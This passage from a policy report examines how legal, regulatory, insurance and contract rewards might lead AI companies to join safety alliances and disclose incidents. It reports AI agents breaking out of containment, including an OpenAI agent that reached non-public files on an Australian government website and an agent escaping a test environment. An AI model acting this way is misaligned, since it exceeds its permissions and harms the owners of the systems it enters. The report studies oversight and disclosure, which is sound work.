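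Meta is not among the three planners. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. His position is that a company can act responsibly without coordinating with rivals, but that does not rule out sharing information. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord.

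Reports conflict on whether the Authority has launched, but the best evidence indicates that it had not by early December 2026. In September, The Information cited people familiar with the plan as saying that the launch was targeted for the end of the year or early 2027. Since then, no founding document, list of members or chief executive appears to have become public. The milestones that the White House announced after meeting the accord's signatories on 3 December, as reported by CNA, do not mention the Authority, although they would not necessarily cover a private body. The plan has therefore not missed its target date, but the Authority has no conduct to assess yet.

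### Project Glasswing and access as a reward

Anthropic offers a much more tangible benefit through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic restricted access to the model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting such flaws. According to Meserole, it was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of these skills.

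Access to such a model is strictly a member-only benefit, because Anthropic can refuse an applicant or withdraw access. A participant benefits even if nobody else joins. In the earlier worked example, a company needed 20 existing members to justify a membership cost of $300,000. If access to a model were worth more than $300,000 a year to the company, it would gain from joining even as the first member.

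Outsiders also benefit, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. This wider benefit is a by-product, as in Olson's account of lobbies. Glasswing also avoids the dilemma of whether to publish warnings, since publishing a repair doesn't reduce the value of access to the model.

The benefit of access to a restricted model may not last, however. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and access to any one model becomes less valuable as others catch up. An alliance that attracts members with a restricted model this year could lose them next year, when they can buy one as good.

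Demand for Glasswing would also be weak evidence of whether companies will report their failures, because accepting a powerful security tool serves an organization's own interest and doesn't require it to disclose any. Anthropic could make access conditional on reporting serious incidents, which would reward the behaviour an alliance most needs. But its competitors are unlikely to want to depend on Anthropic for access or send it reports of their mistakes, so a neutral body would be better placed to set such a condition.

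### Sharing attacks and sharing failures

In these arrangements, companies seem more willing to share some kinds of information than others. A likely reason is that who gets blamed depends on the kind of information shared.

| Information | Who is likely to get the blame | Where companies share it | Public evidence of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside attacker's identity or methods | The attacker | Frontier Model Forum, existing ISACs | Both report regular sharing but give no AI figures |
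| A flaw in another company's software | The software's vendor | Gold Eagle; vendors directly | Official and company descriptions |
| A weakness in the company's own model | The developer, though rivals' models may have the same weakness | Frontier Model Forum | The Forum reports sharing but gives no figures |
| A break-in or other harm by the company's own agent | The company | Public statements, notices to victims, SAFE if members adopt it | Several disclosures, often late |

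A company that warns others about an attacker loses little and may get useful information back. But if it reports that its own AI agent broke into someone else's system, it admits that its controls failed. Customers may leave, the victim may sue and a regulator may investigate. Self-interested companies would therefore share information about attacks promptly but be slow to disclose their own failures.

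The same event can fall into either category, depending on who reports it. The July incident was an attack by an unknown intruder from Hugging Face's perspective, and a failure to contain its own agents from OpenAI's. An alliance that includes likely victims can therefore learn about some failures without the company responsible reporting them, as long as the victims notice.

In an earlier break-in, in June, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found out in August, when it searched 50 petabytes of data after the Hugging Face incident. It notified the Australian government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

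OpenAI could not report a breach it had not found, so the delay before August is evidence of poor monitoring rather than reluctance. The later delay, which lasted between 10 and 40 days depending on when in August OpenAI identified the breach, is more relevant to whether it was reluctant to report. If SAFE had applied and its reporting period had started when OpenAI identified the breach, the confidential first report would have been due by 4 September at the latest. In the Hugging Face case, where the victim had already gone public, OpenAI announced its responsibility within about a day.

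That contrast fits the idea that companies report failures faster when they cannot hide them. But two cases are weak evidence, and these two differ in other ways. Hugging Face was a known victim and the emergency was ongoing, whereas the Australian case turned up in a vast search of old records. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to hear at once. He also conceded that the company should have been much faster, but he did not commit to a deadline for future cases.

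The pattern extends beyond these two cases. CNA reports that OpenAI and other AI companies disclosed a series of agent break-outs, often weeks or months after they happened. Some companies did so only after independent researchers had discovered the incidents. The argument's central comparison is incomplete, however, because there is no equivalent record of how quickly the same companies share news of outside attackers, and they may be slow to share that too.

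However, some AI companies have disclosed their own failures. OpenAI told Australia about a breach that the Australian government seems not to have noticed. OpenAI also introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic described its failed tests ten days after OpenAI's admission. A company may find it easier to admit a failure when a rival has just admitted a worse one, or it may fear that people will start looking for similar cases. An alliance could make admissions easier by publishing several members' failures together, so that no company has to go first.

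Companies also have reason to fear the consequences of disclosing an incident. On 30 September, the FTC revealed that it was investigating how AI companies disclosed and contained incidents involving agents. According to AI Central, the FTC planned to demand testimony from executives and from METR, a non-profit that had examined several of the incidents. If a company invites an independent investigator, that investigator may later have to testify, which could make the company less open next time. But the investigation also makes silence riskier, because late disclosure is under scrutiny.

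Confidentiality makes it hard to draw a firmer conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum covers dangerous autonomous behaviour, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have told the other members about break-outs well before the public knew. Such disclosures would be the best evidence against the distinction, but the agreement's confidentiality would hide them. Even if the two companies disclosed no break-outs, the Forum could still accurately report that its members successfully share information about jailbreaks and threats.

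The Forum could settle much of this without naming any company by publishing yearly totals for each category, the share of reports that concern the reporting company's own systems, and the typical number of days between discovery and report. With only six members, it might have to combine several years of the rarest cases so that nobody could guess which company was responsible.

Those totals would still omit failures that companies kept to themselves. Independent researchers could help estimate how many are missing by checking which of the incidents they discover had already been reported to an alliance. If they found ten break-outs and the companies had reported six of them, the reporting rate would be 60 per cent for incidents that outsiders can detect. The rate would probably be lower for incidents that leave no trace outside the company.

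## Legal, regulatory and commercial rewards for AI companies that sign up

An alliance can reward its members only with what it controls, such as warnings, test environments and the use of its name. Governments, insurers and large customers can offer more valuable rewards: easier legal compliance, protection from lawsuits, cheaper insurance or contracts. AI companies have signed several safety pledges since 2023, mostly without receiving any of these.

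### What 16 companies did after signing in 2023

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In return they received public credit, and perhaps some influence over later rules. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

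Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it met each one. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

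OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent, although Apple had been a signatory for only five months. The average score was 53.3 per cent. The results on information sharing show that a company can join a forum and contribute little to it.

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
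| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with government | 2 |

All 16 companies met the first indicator by belonging to a large research consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. This was easy because the pledge committed them to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" that "can facilitate" the sharing of information about risks. A company that joined a forum but shared no information could still claim to have kept that part of the pledge.

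A score of zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, not that they found a company broke a commitment. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company that warned a rival in confidence might leave no public trace. The scores also can't show whether signing changed companies' behaviour, because the study did not compare signatories with other companies or with their own earlier conduct. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces.

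Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74.4 per cent on average, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership itself accounts for at most 3.3 percentage points of this gap, because it was the main way to satisfy the indicator for a forum that shares information about risks. The Forum's members are also large developers that publish a great deal about their models, whereas some of the other signatories mostly do not develop models. The gap is therefore poor evidence that joining the Forum made its members more careful.

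Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that someone could steal to copy a model. They averaged 17 per cent, and 11 scored zero. (The study also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but this is impossible if, as it reports, 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 per cent.) Companies have a good reason to keep some security measures secret. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

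### The White House Accord and the Paris call

Two more pledges followed in 2026. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and President Macron of France brought together governments and companies for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November.

| | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
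| Governments that signed | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
| Notable absences | Microsoft, AMD and Palantir, whose executives attended the meeting | Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments |
| What companies promised | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee | Disclosure of known risks, independent evaluation, ways to shut models down, and warnings about serious incidents |
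| Enforcement | None in law | No published timetable or penalties |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the Accord's signatories and describes its four layers of control. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the executives who attended without signing. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names the signatories in Paris, who also included four civil society groups. BetaKit notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China were absent.

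Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both at the White House and in Paris. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and the company later signed in Paris. Google and Meta signed at the White House but not in Paris. A company's general attitude to safety does not easily explain these choices. Google and Meta may have cared more about pleasing Washington, or they may have objected to something in the Paris text. Microsoft did not necessarily refuse to sign at the White House, because only some guests may have been invited to sign.

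Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The external audit is the most demanding term, but the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass very different tests. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might eventually solve this problem.

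The Paris call goes further on information sharing. Its signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). But they agreed only to study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism for cooperation. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

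In Paris, governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. This clarity could be valuable to companies, but it is no reason to sign. A government that clarifies its liability law normally does so for every company, so Google and Meta would benefit too.

Even the reputational gains may be limited to a few countries. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the talks, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* does not list their countries among the signatories. Japan's prime minister stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

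### What signing the EU's code changes

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a more definite reward because it is tied to a law. The AI Act imposes duties on every company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it signs the code. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

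A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions about them. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and the Act lets it take their commitments into account when setting fines. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to impose them from August 2026.

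A company that signs the code gets a more predictable regulator and less work in proving that it complies with the Act. Only signatories get these benefits, and the first company to sign gets them even if no other company follows. The code is not a safe harbor, so a signatory that breaks the Act can still be liable, and the code doesn't protect it from customers' lawsuits.

More than 20 companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI objected to the copyright rules and signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

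Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code went well beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty for developers, whereas the Commission was offering legal certainty as a benefit of signing. A company that thinks a code demands more than the law does may prefer to argue its case under the law alone. The Commission can make that choice less attractive by examining non-signatories closely. If it doesn't, signatories will have taken on extra work for little benefit.

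The code also rewards incident reporting. Signatories with the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, with the first report due between two and 15 days after they learn of the incident, depending on the harm. But other developers learn about a failure only if the AI Office or the company tells them.

### A defence against lawsuits

Early versions of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a stronger reward. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models, and a certified developer would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. A company seeking certification for legal protection would have to check whether the amended bill kept the defence.

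The value of such a defence depends on how much liability a company faces without it, so a company that is unlikely to be sued would gain almost nothing. For example, a company with a 1-in-50 chance each year of losing a $30 million lawsuit would have an expected cost of $600,000 a year. A defence that halved that chance would be worth $300,000 a year, the same as the cost of membership in the earlier worked example.

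If a certified model injures someone and the company's defence succeeds, the victim may go uncompensated. Legislators could reduce this problem by allowing the defence only against punitive damages, or by requiring certified companies to carry insurance that pays victims regardless of fault.

Lawmakers can also impose the same duties on everyone. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had advanced laws on the most capable models. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists their main elements as published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents and independent audits. Once the law requires a company to report an incident, an alliance can't present reporting as a voluntary act that deserves a reward. The alliance could still save members work if a regulator let one report meet both the legal requirements and the alliance's own.

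### Government testing and an open consortium

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that scored on sharing information with government, earned their scores through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that the government has since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements let government specialists work directly with a company's models and assess their risks. The company has to give outsiders access to a valuable system and help them test it, but it can learn about dangers its own staff missed, including some that only people with access to classified information would recognize.

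Lehane also gives OpenAI's commercial reason to support federal testing. In July 2026, the government was already testing models before it had finished its testing framework. He argued that developers needed a consistent, repeatable process, which would get the most capable models to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure sooner. He wanted CAISI to play a central part and warned against a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI therefore expects testing to bring faster access to important customers and fewer conflicting rules, as well as safer models. A small developer with no government customers would have less to gain.

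NIST's consortium required much less. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) explains that any organization could join if it could contribute expertise, products, data or models. A member had to sign a research agreement but could choose to contribute something harmless, such as an employee's time. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in about ten weeks, and by June 2025 it had stopped accepting new letters.

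This response shows that many organizations will join a body when membership is cheap and carries a government's name, but it provides little evidence about whether they would share failures. The consortium was set up to develop ways of measuring whether AI is trustworthy, and NIST promised that its work would be open and transparent, so outsiders could use the results too. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that companies used the consortium to exchange information about risks or to give the government non-public information.

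By the end of 2024, only two of the 16 companies had testing agreements, but those two had opened their models to people who could find faults. A government could recruit companies through the consortium, then offer testing to members that want it. But CAISI has a limited number of specialists, and thorough tests of a few advanced models probably protect the public more than superficial tests of hundreds.

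### Antitrust law and safety talks between rivals

A government can also encourage companies to share information by removing the antitrust risk. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, but they judge most exchanges of information by their likely effect on competition. The risk therefore depends on what the companies share and what they do next.

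*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, September 2026), a Bloomberg report, described a bill from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff. The bill would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption for exchanging information about systems that escape human control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to steal data. The table applies that description to some exchanges an alliance might want.

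| Exchange between rivals | Antitrust risk | Within the proposed exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that gets models to help make a biological weapon | Low | Yes |
| An account of how an agent escaped from a test environment | Low, if it leaves out commercial plans | Yes |
| A chatbot's tendency to give customers wrong refund advice | Low | Apparently not |
| The planned release date of a new model | Higher, because rivals could adjust their own plans | Only if it is part of a warning about a listed threat, and perhaps not then |
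| A joint promise to delay new models | High, because it restricts what customers can buy | Apparently not, since it goes beyond sharing information |
| The prices that members will charge to recover safety costs | Very high | No |

Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, and compared their talks to cooperation between airlines. Asianet Newsable, summarizing a report of his remarks, adds that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation and not a broader agreement to slow development, which would have been legally riskier. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave some support to his view in 2014, when they stated that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

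If OpenAI is right, antitrust law does not explain why companies withhold reports of their failures. But OpenAI is already talking to its rivals, so it has a reason not to say publicly that the talks might be illegal. It can also afford specialist lawyers, while a start-up might avoid such talks altogether. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies belong, has asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law allows.

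The chair of the FTC, which enforces antitrust law, has added to the doubt by describing the leading developers' safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors. Companies that fear such an official would benefit most from an antitrust exemption. The exemption should still let the FTC act against a safety standard whose main effect is to exclude smaller rivals.

An unnamed source told Bloomberg that Congress had folded the Banks–Schiff proposal into the annual defense bill, although any AI proposal seemed to have little chance of passing that year. The bill was still pending at the start of December, so AI companies did not yet have the exemption. If it passes, companies will still need a reason to share information, as they did under the 2015 Act.

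### How an insurance discount would work

Insurers set premiums to cover the claims they expect, plus their costs and profit, so they have a reason to charge less to companies that have fewer accidents. Suppose an operator pays $2 million a year to insure against harm from its AI agents, and alliance members cost insurers 10 per cent less than other companies. An insurer could offer the operator $200,000 off for joining. If membership costs $300,000, the discount alone would not cover it, but an operator with a $3 million premium would break even.

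An insurer can offer alliance members a discount even if joining does not make them safer. If careful companies are more likely to join, membership still identifies customers likely to make fewer claims. The public, however, needs membership to make companies safer, since a discount for companies that were already careful prevents no accidents. The discount also may not last. Once it is known, careless companies will join to get it, and membership will no longer predict fewer claims unless the alliance checks how its members behave.

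*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes better evidence for insurers. They could ask which standards an auditor had checked a company against, use the audit report to speed up their own assessment, and consider AI agents' performance test scores when setting prices. Past claims are less useful for AI than for house fires because AI systems change quickly. By the time an insurer has three years of claims, its customers may be running quite different agents.

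Most insurers can't yet offer such discounts. The risk from AI agents mainly falls under what the industry calls silent coverage, where older policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes may pay for AI losses without mentioning them. An insurer that hasn't priced the risk can't charge a safer company less for it. Some insurers have started to exclude AI losses, which also leaves them with nothing to discount. A few have begun to cover AI explicitly, but on inconsistent terms.

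No insurer appears to offer a discount for joining any of the AI alliances described so far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that by 2030 insurers could explicitly cover AI agents for losses in the billions of dollars, provided the industry coordinates. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that market. Demand seems strong, since more than 90 per cent of business leaders in one survey it cites wanted insurance tailored to advanced AI, though they may not all be willing to pay for it.

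Three companies provide the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments, which makes the problem harder because one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. The proposal recommends that insurers exclude such losses for now. An operator that joined an alliance might therefore get a discount for controlling its own agents but have no cover if its supplier's model failed.

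Under the proposal, the developers of those models would insure one another against catastrophic risks through a dedicated mutual. American nuclear utilities already do something similar, and their insurer uses the industry's own inspections. Each AI developer would have money at stake in the others' safety, and so a reason to demand candid reports. But with so few developers, one large claim could exhaust the fund, so governments might have to cover the worst losses.

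Insurance could also directly reward companies for sharing information about incidents. The proposal would have insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A company that had just suffered a large loss would want the payout badly enough to explain what went wrong. At first the report would help only the insurer, but it would help other operators if insurers pooled their findings in a shared incident database, as the proposal also recommends, and removed details that identify customers.

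### Contracts that require membership

A large customer can offer a simpler reward by buying only from members of an alliance. Suppose an operator sells $5 million of AI services a year to a government and keeps 20 per cent as profit. If the government required membership, staying out would cost the operator $1 million a year, more than the $300,000 cost of joining. It would join even if it were the first member and learned nothing from the others. An operator with sales of only $1 million a year to that government would lose $200,000 a year by staying out, and might give up the contract instead of joining.

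A government can make its contracts conditional on joining an alliance or on meeting a standard. Requiring membership gives companies a strong reason to join, but it also lets the alliance's members decide who can sell to the government. If large developers ran the alliance, they could set fees or rules that kept smaller competitors out. A government can avoid this by also accepting companies that prove they meet an equivalent standard. Membership would then be a convenient way to qualify, but a company could also get the contract without joining or sharing anything with its rivals.

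No government appears to require suppliers to belong to an AI safety alliance. The closest requirement in force is probably the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, which many vendors filled out with vague answers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends wider use of private standards in public contracts.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested rewarding participants with access to AI. Lehane quotes his proposal for an international forum, led by the United States, that would set standards and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". For an operator whose products depend on the best models, losing access would hurt more than a higher insurance premium. But the companies that sell those models would gain influence over who could use them, and an operator could avoid the rules by switching to an open model.

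### Whether companies would comply only on paper

Critics of safe harbors object that these rewards encourage companies to adopt safety policies for the legal protection without necessarily following them. Responsible Care provides some support for this objection, since outside certification of chemical companies' management systems had no clear effect on emissions or accidents. A legal reward could do more damage than ineffective certification, because a company might keep its protection after causing the harm that the policy was meant to prevent.

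Defenders can reply that outsiders can verify whether a company has earned the reward. How well verification deters faking depends on the chance of being caught and the consequences. Suppose that legal protection is worth $1 million to a company, real compliance costs $400,000, and faking it costs nothing. An honest company gains $600,000. If auditors catch 20 per cent of fakers and withdraw their protection, a faker gains $800,000 on average, which is more than an honest company does. Auditors would have to catch more than 40 per cent of fakers to make honesty more profitable. If fakers also had to pay a $1 million penalty when caught, catching slightly more than 20 per cent would be enough.

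Auditors can reach such rates only if the conditions are specific. Wang and colleagues at first disagreed on about a quarter of their scores, largely because the White House had worded its commitments vaguely. They recommend that commitments be precise and name the evidence needed to fulfil them, and that each company report publicly on what it has done, perhaps six months after signing. An auditor can compare the date an engineer found a break-in with the date the company reported it, but can hardly measure whether the company has "empowered" its safety team.

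Some conditions will still be hard to verify from documents, such as whether a company's AI agents stay within their permissions. For these, a government could make protection depend on tests by an evaluator that the company neither chooses nor pays directly. The evaluator would need access to the system customers use and permission to return without notice. Otherwise, a company could prepare a compliant version just for the test.

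Even good tests will miss failures that leave no trace outside the company. A legislature could deal with some of these by withdrawing protection for any incident that the company knew about and did not report. A company that stayed silent would then be at risk for years, because a former employee or a victim's lawyer might find the record. This would be more likely if the governments that signed the Paris call set up the confidential whistleblower channels they promised in it.
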